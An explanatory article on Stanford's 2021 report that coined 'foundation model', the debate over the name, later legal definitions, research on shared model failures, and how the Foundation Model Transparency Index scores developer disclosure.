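# Stanford's Foundation Models Report and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

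## The 2021 report and its definition of a foundation model

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The models behind today's chatbots are familiar examples. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term in August 2021 in a report of about 200 pages. Since October 2023, a Stanford-led team has published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose about the foundation models they build.

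The report grew out of an informal group of students, faculty and researchers that formed at Stanford in March 2021. Some did AI research, others wanted to use the models in medicine or law, and others worried about the economics and the ethics. In their discussions, they kept finding that they knew too little about each other's subjects. The group became the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), part of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). When Stanford HAI announced the center in *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021), it had more than 175 researchers from over ten departments, and the computer scientist Percy Liang was its director. Liang initiated the report and set its framing, and he and Rishi Bommasani led the writing. The report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021),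 has 26 sections on capabilities, applications, technology and society. A different subset of the more than 100 authors wrote each section, and not all the authors hold every view in the report. Google and Microsoft were among the center's funders as of July 2022, though the authors state that this money had no direct connection with the report.

Besides the index, the center's main projects are HELM, a public benchmark of language models; Levanter, software for training them; Ecosystem Graphs, a record of which models, datasets and products depend on which; and work on openly released models.

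### Pretraining, adaptation and scale

In machine learning, a model learns from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. To sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, a programmer collects a few thousand that people have already labelled. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, until the model's answers match the labels. Labelling costs money, which limits how much a model can learn this way.

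Self-supervision avoids the limit by creating training exercises from the raw data. BERT, a language model from Google, learned by predicting words that the training software had hidden in sentences such as "I like ___ sprouts". The hidden word is the label, so nobody has to supply one, and there are as many exercises as there is text. This first round of training is called pretraining. What the model learns about words and their contexts is useful for other tasks, even though hardly anyone needs missing words filled in. Our programmer can train the pretrained BERT a little further on the labelled reviews. This second step, called fine-tuning, is one form of adaptation.

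OpenAI's GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word. It has 175 billion parameters, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2, and people can adapt it without changing any of them. The user writes an instruction (a prompt), perhaps with a few worked examples, and the model continues the text. Researchers call this in-context learning. According to *Foundation models in brief* (Schneider, 2022), GPT-3 can complete "4+5 =" although OpenAI did not train it on any mathematics task.

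The report acknowledges that self-supervision and the reuse of trained models were both decades old by 2021. The change was in scale, which the report attributes to faster chips (a tenfold gain in speed and memory over four years), a network design that makes good use of them (the Transformer), and far more training data.

### What the definition covers

Under the report's definition, a foundation model is "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)", and people can adapt it to "a wide range of downstream tasks", where "downstream" means later in the chain that leads to a user.

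A spam filter trained only on labelled emails fails both parts of the definition, because its data is narrow and it does a single job. If its maker had instead fine-tuned BERT to spot spam, the filter still wouldn't be a foundation model, but it would be built on one. GPT-3 clearly meets the definition. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pairs of images and text from the web, also does, because the definition doesn't limit the data to language.

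The definition doesn't settle whether older image models such as AlexNet are foundation models. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories, and researchers fine-tuned models like it for other visual tasks. Learning from labels doesn't rule these models out, because the definition describes training as only "generally" using self-supervision. Whether they qualify depends on whether ImageNet is broad and whether those other tasks make a wide range, but the definition sets no threshold for either and no minimum size.

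A chatbot product such as ChatGPT falls outside the definition because it is a system that combines a foundation model with any filters and rules the company has added. The distinction between a foundation model and its derivatives is less clear. Codex, the OpenAI model behind the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, was developed from GPT-3, yet the report classifies it as a foundation model too.

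In Stanford HAI's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), Bommasani and Liang explain why existing terms did not fit. "Language model" was too narrow for a class that includes models of images, speech and proteins. "Pretrained model" suggested that everything noteworthy happens after pretraining. "General-purpose model", which the report also considers, conveys the range of uses but not that the model is unfinished and that somebody has to build on it. After several weeks of debate, and a tournament among candidates that included "pluripotent model" and "inframodel", the center settled on "foundation" to describe the role a model plays for whatever is built on it. Critics objected to the name as soon as the report came out, and two months later Bommasani and Liang pointed out that foundations can be shaky.

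### Emergence and homogenization

The report sums up the significance of foundation models in two words, emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that training produces behaviour nobody explicitly built. Homogenization means that many applications come to rely on the same methods or the same few models. The report traces both through thirty years of AI research.

In the 1990s machine learning began to displace hand-specified procedures. Systems learned how to do a task from data, and one generic algorithm could serve many applications. Experts in vision or language still had to write code that turned raw pixels or words into useful features. From about 2010, deep learning used large neural networks that found their own features in the raw input, and one network design could serve many applications. In the third stage, that of foundation models, whole functions emerge. GPT-3 can take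 its task from a prompt, though nobody trained it to do so or expected that it would. Applications now share the trained model itself. By 2021 almost every leading system for processing language was adapted from BERT or one of a few similar models.

Sharing a model is attractive because one improvement to BERT improves everything built on it. But the report warns that sharing is risky when a model's abilities emerge. Because they emerge, the developer has no full list of the model's abilities or flaws, and an unforeseen flaw can pass to every system built on it. An employer and a lender with nothing else in common might turn away the same person for the same hidden reason. The report compares this to a defective part used in many makes of car, and notes that a foundation model is much harder to inspect.

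A year later "emergence" acquired a second meaning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues, including Bommasani and Liang, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell distinguish the two meanings in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) and cite the example of three-digit addition, on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric, as when a test gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports thresholds that persist even under continuous metrics. The argument about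 inherited flaws can hold in either case, because a behaviour that improves smoothly with scale may still be one that nobody built or thought to look for.

### Do shared parts produce shared failures?

The other half of the argument is open to experiment, and Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested it. Suppose several decision-makers each use a model. A systemic failure occurs when every one of those models fails the same person. Inaccurate models will produce some of these by bad luck alone, so the team divided the observed rate by the rate that chance would give:

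H = (share of people whom every model fails) ÷ (failure rate of model 1 × failure rate of model 2 × …)

If two models each fail one person in ten and their errors are independent, both should fail one person in a hundred. If both actually fail five in a hundred, H is 5.

The first experiments tested the effect of sharing training data. The team used datasets common in research on algorithmic fairness, including 1,000 German credit contracts and US census records on 3.6 million people, and trained a separate model for each of several predictions, such as whether a person has a job or health insurance. The models were trained either on the same people's records or each on its own random sample from the same source. Sharing the records generally raised H across four types of model, with some exceptions. Error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, so checking accuracy alone would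 not have revealed the difference. In the census data, the overlap in failures was also greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit by group can miss a person whom every model fails.

The hypothesis had less support when the shared component was a foundation model. Using photographs of celebrities, the team built one detector for earrings and another for necklaces in three ways: from scratch, by fine-tuning all of CLIP's parameters, and by "probing", which trains only a small classifier on top of a frozen CLIP. Failures overlapped most between the detectors built from scratch, where the hypothesis predicted the least overlap. Bommasani and colleagues conjecture that CLIP's much wider training data kept its derivatives from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs. The detectors built from scratch also shared training data, since both learned from those photographs, so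 the experiment did not compare sharing with not sharing.

Among the systems that used CLIP, probing produced more overlap than fine-tuning. The same was true of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on four text-classification tasks, although the team could compare only groups there, not individuals. Overlap does seem to depend on how much of the foundation model is preserved during adaptation, but the number of unchanged parameters is a poor measure of this. A method that leaves 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged produced about as much overlap as fine-tuning, which changes all of them.

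Homogenization may not require a common model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 language models, from many companies, to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. More accurate models matched more often, even across companies and designs. Part of this agreement must come from the questions, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and the one-in-three baseline doesn't account for that. Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. Around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about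 0.3% under independent random rankings. However, all the firms were filling the same job, so the same applicants were poor matches for all of them.

Evidence from real decisions arrived in 2026 with *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The paper used four million job applications that one vendor, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers by scoring how applicants played online games. The vendor's models are classifiers for particular jobs, not foundation models, but they share a maker and most of their input. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% received a "do not recommend" for all ten, more than independent decisions would produce. The paper also reanalysed an earlier study that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, and found that those rejections looked independent. The comparison is not quite fair, because the earlier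 researchers designed their applications to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ways that any screener might notice. Those differences may explain some of the excess rejections.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives a different reason for doubt. If each firm hires its favourite among the candidates still available, a candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, even when every firm uses the same ranking. This argument works better for final hiring than for screening against a fixed cut-off, where one candidate getting a job does not help the others pass.

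### From data to deployment

In the 2021 report, Bommasani and colleagues divide a model's path into five stages, and harm can enter well before or after training. In data creation, people write, photograph or measure things, often for purposes unrelated to AI. Curation turns the results into a dataset, and even the most permissive crawl of the web involves some selection. Training produces the foundation model. When the aim is a product, adaptation means building a whole system around the model, with its own rules and filters. Deployment puts that system in front of people and is the only stage at which it affects them directly.

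A different organization may handle each stage, which makes it hard to judge a foundation model by itself. A model that can produce abusive text might be tolerable if the firm adapting it filters the output. Yet many researchers and practitioners work only on training, so the report recommends that they test their models on stand-ins for a representative set of later uses and publish the results in something like the data sheets that come with metals and plastics.

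In 2021 almost all research on building foundation models took place in companies. In a Stanford University podcast episode a year after the center's founding, Liang connected its origin with the fact that industry was driving all the large models. The report describes two dangers in this. Companies have little reason to serve people who cannot pay, much as drug companies neglect malaria, or to consider harms to others, such as lost jobs. And social questions tend to come up only after the technical decisions, whereas a university has ethicists, lawyers and economists on hand from the start. The academics who wrote the report were arguing for academia's role here, and their point about incentives supports any body outside the market as much as it supports a university.

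The practical obstacle was money. Universities could study small models and extrapolate, because many measures of performance improve predictably with size, but the report objected that some abilities, including in-context learning, had appeared only in large models. This argument does rely on the later, disputed sense of emergence. If such abilities grow gradually, small models are more informative than the report suggested. The report proposed public computing infrastructure, citing the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider as precedents and a planned US National Research Cloud as a first step. It also considered volunteer computing, in which members of the public lend their machines, though slow connections between home computers make it hard to train a large model that way.

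The report also called for professional norms, since law tends to lag behind evidence of harm and the field had not agreed even on when a model is safe to release. It said developers should release models in stages and admit outside auditors, with a neutral board deciding who gets early access so that a company cannot favour its gentler critics. Systems built on a model should carry labels that let people trace a problem to its source, and developers should have a channel for receiving reports of flaws. The report added that sometimes the right choice is not to build, and that "someone else will" is not a sufficient reason to go ahead. The reporting channel was still missing in 2025, when Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* said that many researchers who find a flaw either keep it to themselves or tell only one affected company.

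Auditors also need access to models and data, and the report complained that developers were giving outsiders less and less. Deep learning researchers had made a habit of publishing code and datasets, but this was starting to change with foundation models. OpenAI had not released GPT-3, and let only a limited pool of people use it through an interface. It had also withheld the dataset for GPT-2. Anyone could download BERT, but the vast majority of researchers could not afford to repeat that kind of training. Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets, encouraged users to post a voluntary card on biases and social impact, but few filled one in. Two years later, the transparency index began to measure how much each company was withholding.

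## The dispute over the name "foundation model"

In August 2021, the month the report appeared, the center held a workshop on foundation models, and critics there and online attacked the name. Some objected to the word "foundation" and what it implies, some doubted the technology, and others objected to Stanford's backing of it. Critics often made more than one of these complaints, and answering one may not answer the others.

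### Castles in the air

Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, writes in *Response on "Foundation Models"* that he likes the idea of training big generic models and then fine-tuning them. His own group did so in 2014, when it pretrained an object detector on ImageNet. He questions the claim, which he thinks the name implies, that large language models are a template for all AI research, and he compares it to earlier claims about logic and expert systems. He allows that the Stanford group may not have intended to claim so much.

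Malik's case against the claim starts from the embodiment hypothesis in cognitive science, which holds that intelligence develops as an agent senses its surroundings and acts on them. Language models learn from text and do neither. Malik concludes that research which neglects perception, action, common-sense physics and the understanding of other minds is unlikely to reach "wide" AI, though it may do well at narrow tasks. He therefore calls the models "castles in the air", though he adds that they are quite useful castles. He doesn't think AI has to copy how a baby develops.

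In their reply for Stanford HAI, Bommasani and Liang quote Malik's list of what AI needs and agree with it, but they deny that foundation models must lack these things. CLIP learned from images paired with text, MERLOT learned from YouTube videos with transcribed speech, and PIGLeT joined a language model to a neural model of physical dynamics. They say they neither make nor believe the larger claim, since a foundation model is one component of an AI system. Their reply settles most of the dispute over the word and refutes the premise that a foundation model learns only from text. It addresses action less fully, because CLIP and MERLOT learned from recordings of the world without having to act in it.

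Since then, models without bodies have helped with mathematical problems that people had been unable to solve for generations. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions formally verified progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It also mentions a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers, in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Malik expected language models to do well at narrow AI, but if that category includes mathematics, it must also include programming and much of science, which would leave the word "narrow" with little meaning.

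Kelly and colleagues at Google studied how often such models fail at things people find easy. They gathered embarrassing mistakes from social media, sorted them by the skill involved, and built a test of 544 new questions. One requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from 18 models, and extra time to reason helped far less with visual perception than with text.

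Those mistakes are not a random sample of what models get wrong. The team kept an initial question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd. The 73% also depends on how many questions use pictures.

Still, other tests have found the same weakness. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failed answers to intuitive questions about images, and traces 53% to perception, 41% to inferring what the image only implies, and 5% to abstract reasoning. On questions about what an object can be used for or whether something is within reach, the models mostly misjudged size and fit, close to the common-sense physics on Malik's list. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), whose tasks include counting the separate regions in a picture, three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%.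 That was in July, and stronger models have come out since.

So Malik had good reason to worry about perception. But the results fit badly with the castle metaphor, because if skill with language and logic rested on perception, models that see this poorly should not be able to prove theorems. The tests also don't compare models with and without bodies, so they cannot show whether acting in the world would fix the models' poor perception or whether more and better images would be enough.

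### Can a foundation be unreliable?

In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis begin with the ordinary meaning of "foundation". They point out that software rests on hardware and an operating system, and that a programmer can write a word processor because those layers store and retrieve files with essentially perfect reliability. They argue that a foundation for AI should likewise take in new information, use it dependably, and reason from one point to the next without going astray.

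Marcus and Davis list seven things this would require:

- a running model of the state of the world
- knowledge the system can reuse
- reasoning about how objects and people relate
- a grasp of wholes through their parts, which linguists call compositionality
- common sense about time, space and causes
- the ability to draw conclusions from what it knows
- the ability to reason about human values

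They argue that large pretrained models are an attempt to bypass all of these. They consider the name "foundation model" misleading because the resulting systems can do almost any task well enough for a demonstration but very few reliably.

Marcus and Davis cited several failures of language models. When they gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, it continued with the person drinking the mixture and dying. Another group tried GPT-3 as a medical adviser, and it encouraged a supposed patient to commit suicide. BERT completed both "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a" with "bird". Marcus and Davis added that foundation models were bad at arithmetic and had no natural way to consult a database, so the models could not convert rupees into Danish kroner, which Siri could do.

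In the 2021 report's section on naming, Bommasani and colleagues had already conceded much of this, writing that they do not fully understand the quality of the foundation and cannot say whether it is trustworthy. Marcus and Davis quote this admission and ask why, then, anyone would choose such a grand name. Bommasani and Liang answer that they deliberately chose "foundation" over "foundational". They argue that "foundational" would suggest the models supply fundamental principles, while "foundation" only describes how other people use them, and a foundation can be called shaky.

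The dispute is over whether "foundation" names the role a model plays or claims that the model is sound. Ordinary usage supports Stanford's view that it names a role, since a surveyor can condemn a foundation without denying that it is one. But the report also says that Stanford chose the word to connote stability, safety and security. Stanford meant these as demands on whoever builds the models, though a reader could understandably mistake them for a description of the models.

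The essay's judgement of the technology has aged unevenly. Marcus and Davis called the models "more like parlor tricks than genuine intelligence", which is hard to maintain about something that helps make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem. Their doubts about reliability have held up better. The five best models in Kelly and colleagues' test answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question. Some of that drop is to be expected, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). But the errors still affect anyone who builds on the model, just as an operating system that lost three files in a hundred would be too unreliable to write a word processor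 for.

The problem is clearer in weaker models. Kelly and colleagues group their questions into families of four variants and compare twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Given several chances, every model could solve at least 98.5% of the families, but the least consistent model solved only 18.6% reliably.

The proofs suggest how people manage to build on such a model anyway. A proof checker is a program that mechanically accepts or rejects each step, so the model can make many wrong attempts without harming the final proof. Bommasani and Liang had suggested a similar division of labour in 2021, with foundation models making fast proposals for slower, more structured methods to work through. Marcus and Davis wanted statistical learning integrated with reasoning. Marcus and Davis's objection is weakest where answers are easy to check, but most of it still applies to medical advice,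 which has no equivalent of a proof checker.

### The history behind the old name

Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called the name "foundation model" "an attempt at erasure" in Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces*. She said these systems already had a name, large language models. They had been criticized under that name for years. In December 2020, Google fired Timnit Gebru, the co-leader of its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a research paper that criticized such models. Whittaker argued that someone who looked up "foundation model" would find none of this.

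The word "attempt" implies a motive, and the evidence for that motive is weak. The report's opening paragraph cites the paper that Gebru wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and others as an example of the scrutiny the models were under. The report's authors also wanted a term that covered more than language. Tech Brew corrected its article, which had implied that every foundation model was a language model.

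Bommasani and Liang accept that the new term might lessen or even erase the history and criticism of large language models. They answer that writers should spell out that history, and that the word "foundation" gives the old criticisms more weight, because a flaw in a foundation affects everything built on it. This works for writers who already know the history, but Whittaker was worried about readers who search for the new term and don't know there is anything else to look for.

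Other critics thought the name prematurely settled whether AI should rely on these models. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, whom Marcus and Davis quote, called it a brilliant "PR stunt" that assumed such models would be part of any future of AI. Bender asked on Twitter whether "don't" was a possible answer at the workshop, and whether industry would listen if universities or governments gave it. Bommasani and Liang replied that the current trajectory was not inevitable, and the report had said that sometimes the right choice is not to build. Whittaker doubted the report's remedy, writing that giving more people access to the computing power for these models could also increase the power of the few companies that control it.

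Critics also worried that Stanford's enthusiasm would crowd out other research. Bender feared that exaggerated claims would "suck the oxygen out of the room", and Marcus and Davis agreed. They complained that the report made no use of what linguists know about language or psychologists about cognition, and never mentioned overfitting, the tendency of a model to memorize superficial patterns in its data. Malik, who had worked in AI for forty years, was gentler. He thought the field always over-invested in its current paradigm, and he wanted universities to back many approaches while the big companies worked on language models. Bommasani and Liang answered that attention to foundation models need not displace other work, and that people at the center also pursued research unrelated to these models or even at odds with them. The second point covers only the center, while the critics were concerned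 about the rest of the field, and neither side offered figures on where money or students were going.

### What the law calls a foundation model

Little more than two years after the report, President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model". The definition keeps the report's phrase "broad data" and its qualification that training "generally" uses self-supervision. It adds that the model must have at least tens of billions of parameters and must perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model that meets these criteria counts even if it has safeguards against misuse. BERT, the report's standard example of a foundation model, is far too small to meet this definition.

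The NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, then used plain "foundation model" for this narrower class in its own report, while noting that the AI community used the term more broadly. President Donald Trump rescinded the order, and the definition with it, on 20 January 2025, and a new order in 2026 introduced a category of "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

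The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models", a term close to one that Stanford had rejected because it hid a model's unfinished state. The Act's definition makes up for this by saying that people can integrate the model into a variety of downstream systems. It also requires the model to show significant generality and to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Stanford's 2021 definition does not require competence, so a model that does nothing useful until somebody adapts it can still qualify. The Act treats self-supervised training on large amounts of data as typical but does not require it, and it excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

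The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps Stanford's term, defining a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The bill drops the 2021 definition's mention of self-supervision and adds the requirement about design. That requirement would exclude AlexNet, which the 2021 definition leaves in doubt, because its makers designed it to choose among 1,000 labels. The requirement also fits poorly with the Stanford report's account of emergence, in which training can produce a breadth of ability that nobody planned. Read literally, the bill would exclude a model whose generality surprised its makers.

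This makes little practical difference, because most of the statute's duties, including those to publish safety information, fall on developers of "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Developers can count operations, but neither Stanford nor California has defined "broad" precisely. The threshold will need updating. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of "frontier model". This requirement does not cover the definition of "foundation model". But the legislature did note that foundation models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and may then need further legislation.

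## How the index turns disclosure into a score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) defines transparency as public access to information. It distinguishes this from openness, meaning public access to at least a model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run it. A developer can offer one without the other. Meta let anyone download its Llama 4 model but published no technical report on it. Writer, a US company that sells AI to businesses, kept its weights private but disclosed a great deal about how it built its model. The definition also excludes explanations of why a model gave a particular answer, which some AI researchers call transparency too.

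The index measures disclosure, not good conduct. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, imagine a developer that pays the people who label its data one cent an hour. If it publishes that figure, it earns the point for wages, while a developer that pays $20 an hour but doesn't disclose it earns nothing. Similarly, a developer that publishes test results showing that its model has dangerous abilities earns the same point as one whose model passes every test.

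Some indicators reward a practice as well as its disclosure. The 2025 edition gives one point each for releasing the model's weights, releasing the code that trains and runs it, and running a public programme that rewards people who report flaws.

### Indicators, scorers and points

Each indicator is a yes-or-no question about something a developer could publish, such as the size of its training data. The team drew the original 100 from research and public debate about AI and consulted outside researchers before settling the list. Upstream indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model. Model indicators cover its design, abilities and risks, and downstream indicators cover its distribution and use.

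The team chooses influential companies and tries to include a mix of business types, countries and release policies. It then scores each company on a single flagship model, a choice that can greatly affect the score. In 2023 OpenAI's flagship was GPT-4, whose technical report omitted the model's size, hardware and training method. OpenAI had published the weights and many details of Whisper, a speech model, but these did not count toward its score.

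Two members of the team separately score each indicator 0 or 1, then settle disagreements by discussion. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores (13 developers × 100 indicators) and disagreed on 138, compared with 85.2% agreement in 2023. Scorers would sometimes agree by chance, so the 2023 paper also reports Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two scorers agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. The 2023 value was 0.67, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement. These figures suggest that the scorers interpreted the rules similarly, although they could still have made the same mistakes.

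Developers then see their scores and can contest them. In 2023, eight of the ten did so, disputing nearly nine indicators each and gaining an average of 1.25 points. By 2025, companies were also using this step to disclose more. They clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points.

The final score is the number of indicators a developer satisfies. Weighting them equally is a choice, because a subject gains weight when it is divided into more indicators. In 2025 there were 34 upstream indicators, 30 model indicators and 36 downstream indicators. A developer that disclosed everything about distribution and use and nothing else would score 36, compared with 30 if it disclosed only everything about the model itself. The differences are larger within a domain. Data acquisition is worth 12 points, while the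 cost of building the model is worth one.

### Who supplies the information

The team has gathered its information differently in each edition:

| Edition | Developers scored | Basis of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | the team's search of public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | reports written by the developers |
| 2025 | 13 | seven reports by developers, six by the team |

For the first edition, the team searched for information that the developers themselves had made public by 15 September 2023, and used nothing else. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) replaced this search with reports in which developers addressed every indicator, because searching took a lot of time and could miss information, and scorers had to guess what vague documents meant. Developers could also include facts they had never published, which became public when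 the team released the reports. On average, they disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators. The 2024 scores therefore measure what a company would reveal when asked as well as what a diligent outsider could find.

In 2025 the team contacted 23 developers, but only seven agreed to write reports. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said it was too busy. The team picked six more that it considered too significant to leave out (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) and wrote their reports from public documents. Anthropic and DeepSeek later commented on their draft scores.

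For these six companies, the team also tested an AI search agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. For each indicator, the agent could run up to ten searches of the company's own websites and pages and read any PDF it found. Team members then compared its findings with those of the human searchers. On average per company, the agent missed information the humans had found on 8 of the 100 indicators and found information they had missed on 13. It found more than the humans for five companies and tied with them on Alibaba.

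The agent did best on downstream indicators, where it added information on an average of 8.7 per company and missed it on 2.7. On upstream indicators, it added information on only 0.5 and missed it on 2.8. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because upstream facts are often deep inside a few technical documents, while downstream facts are scattered over many pages, which suits an automated search. The agent also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts had to check everything, and people assigned all the published scores. The judges came from the human team, so the comparison was not independent, and newer models may do better. Still, human searchers overlooked information on about 13 indicators per company in 2025, so the 2023 search probably overlooked some too.

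### What a point requires

DeepSeek met four of the 2025 edition's nine indicators on computing power, which gave it 44% in that area and added four points to its total. It disclosed how long its final training run took, what hardware it used, who provided the hardware, and how it divided computing power among its teams. It did not disclose the amount of computation in the final run, the total including experiments, its energy use, its carbon emissions, or its water use. An expert could estimate the amount of computation in the final run from the hardware and the training time, but developers earn points only for what they state.

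Meta reported 7.38 million hours of computation on Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 4, but not how many chips it used. That total could mean 10,000 chips running for a month or 5,000 running for two. The indicator requires both the type and the amount of hardware, so the disclosure was only partial. A year earlier, Meta had disclosed both for Llama 2, reporting 16,000 Nvidia A100s. Yet chip-hours are more useful than the number of chips for working out how much computation a model took. Yes-or-no scoring hides such differences, because a partial disclosure gets the same score as none.

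The criteria for an indicator can also change. Until 2025, developers could satisfy the capabilities indicator with any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. The team had given credit for descriptions as broad as "text generation", which is true of every language model. Developers must now list the capabilities they specifically optimized for in post-training, the training that follows pretraining, rather than things the model happens to do well.

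This change was part of a redesign that kept only nine of the original indicators unchanged. The team created 36 indicators by modifying, splitting or merging old ones, and wrote 55 new ones. The new subjects include synthetic data (training material that AI models generate), the protocols that AI agents use to connect with other software, and the organization chart of the staff who build the model. The team also tightened the standard for evaluations, so a developer can call an evaluation reproducible only if it publishes the code and prompts that outsiders need to rerun it.

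Other changes made the questions easier to answer. Developers had disclosed nothing on some topics, so the team now asks for the five largest data sources of each kind instead of all of them. This may draw out more answers, but size is a poor guide to sensitivity. For example, a developer wouldn't have to disclose a small collection of pirated books if it ranked sixth.

Developers can also earn a point by explaining that they lack the information and naming the party that holds it. A company that trains its model in a rented data centre, for instance, may not know how much electricity it used. If a contract forbids disclosure, the team generally gives the point to a developer that makes this clear. Companies therefore don't lose points over facts they cannot obtain, and regulators learn whom to ask, but a point no longer guarantees that the public has the information. The company Writer earned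 all five points for usage data in 2025, presumably some of them for explaining that it lacked key information from the businesses that deploy its models.

### Objections to the design

*How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023) argues that the index really measures how well a company documents a commercial product. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, published the critique on its blog the same month the index first appeared.

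The critics regard transparency as a means to ends such as accountability, and doubt that more documents bring more understanding. GPT-4 earned half the available points for training methods and half of those for basic facts about the model, though in their view OpenAI had disclosed nothing of substance about how it was made. They also object to giving credit for writing about possible harms, and ask whether a gun company becomes more transparent by handing out pamphlets on firearm injuries. The comparison is a good argument against crediting general warnings, but a weaker one against crediting test results for a particular model, which outsiders may have no other way to learn.

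The index team accepts that disclosure is not enough. Its 2023 paper calls transparency a precondition for accountability and warns of "transparency-washing", in which companies publish information to look responsible and ward off regulation. Critics complain that the paper lists such dangers but does nothing about them. The stricter rule on reproducible evaluations has since partly answered this objection, because outsiders can rerun a test if they have the code and access to the model. Readers still have to take the developer's word on wages, energy use and data sources.

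Companies can also game a published checklist. EleutherAI predicted a "pay-to-win game" in which rich companies hire staff to write something for every indicator, while small developers and researchers fall behind. The index team had already acknowledged in its 2023 paper that companies could gain points with minor disclosures on easy indicators, and that scorers usually rounded up when a developer deserved about half a point. The team also wrote that a developer could score by stating openly that it does not share certain information. That loophole had at least narrowed by 2025. Google explained at length that figures on its computing power could help competitors and attackers, but only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computation their final training runs used.

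The dispute over weighting stems from how transparency is defined. Lambert understands it as "openness in good faith", and the critics consider access to model weights and training data most fundamental. By their count, these were worth three of the 100 points in 2023. The team replied that releasing the weights also helps a developer earn points for other forms of access and for documenting updates. The critics answered that OpenAI had earned all of those other points for GPT-4 without releasing its weights.

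Neither side's weighting would suit everyone. A researcher checking a developer's claims may learn more from the model weights than from dozens of policy documents, but a data labeler would learn nothing about wages from them. Because the team publishes a score for each indicator, readers can weight the indicators themselves. EleutherAI's criticism that some questions overlap is stronger. The 2023 edition had separate indicators for whether outsiders could search the training data and whether they could access it directly, which were in effect two undeclared levels of credit for one subject.

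The critics' best evidence concerns BLOOMZ, a model from BigScience, an open research collaboration led by Hugging Face. BLOOMZ lost points because BigScience did not explain how users could appeal against enforcement decisions or report which industries used the model. Those questions make sense for a company that runs a paid service, but anyone can download BLOOMZ and use it without telling its makers. The critics counted more than ten questions that did not apply. They also found mistakes. For example, BLOOMZ got no point for disclosing who owned the hardware, although the owner is named in its research paper. The critics gave BLOOMZ 85 out of 100 when they rescored it.

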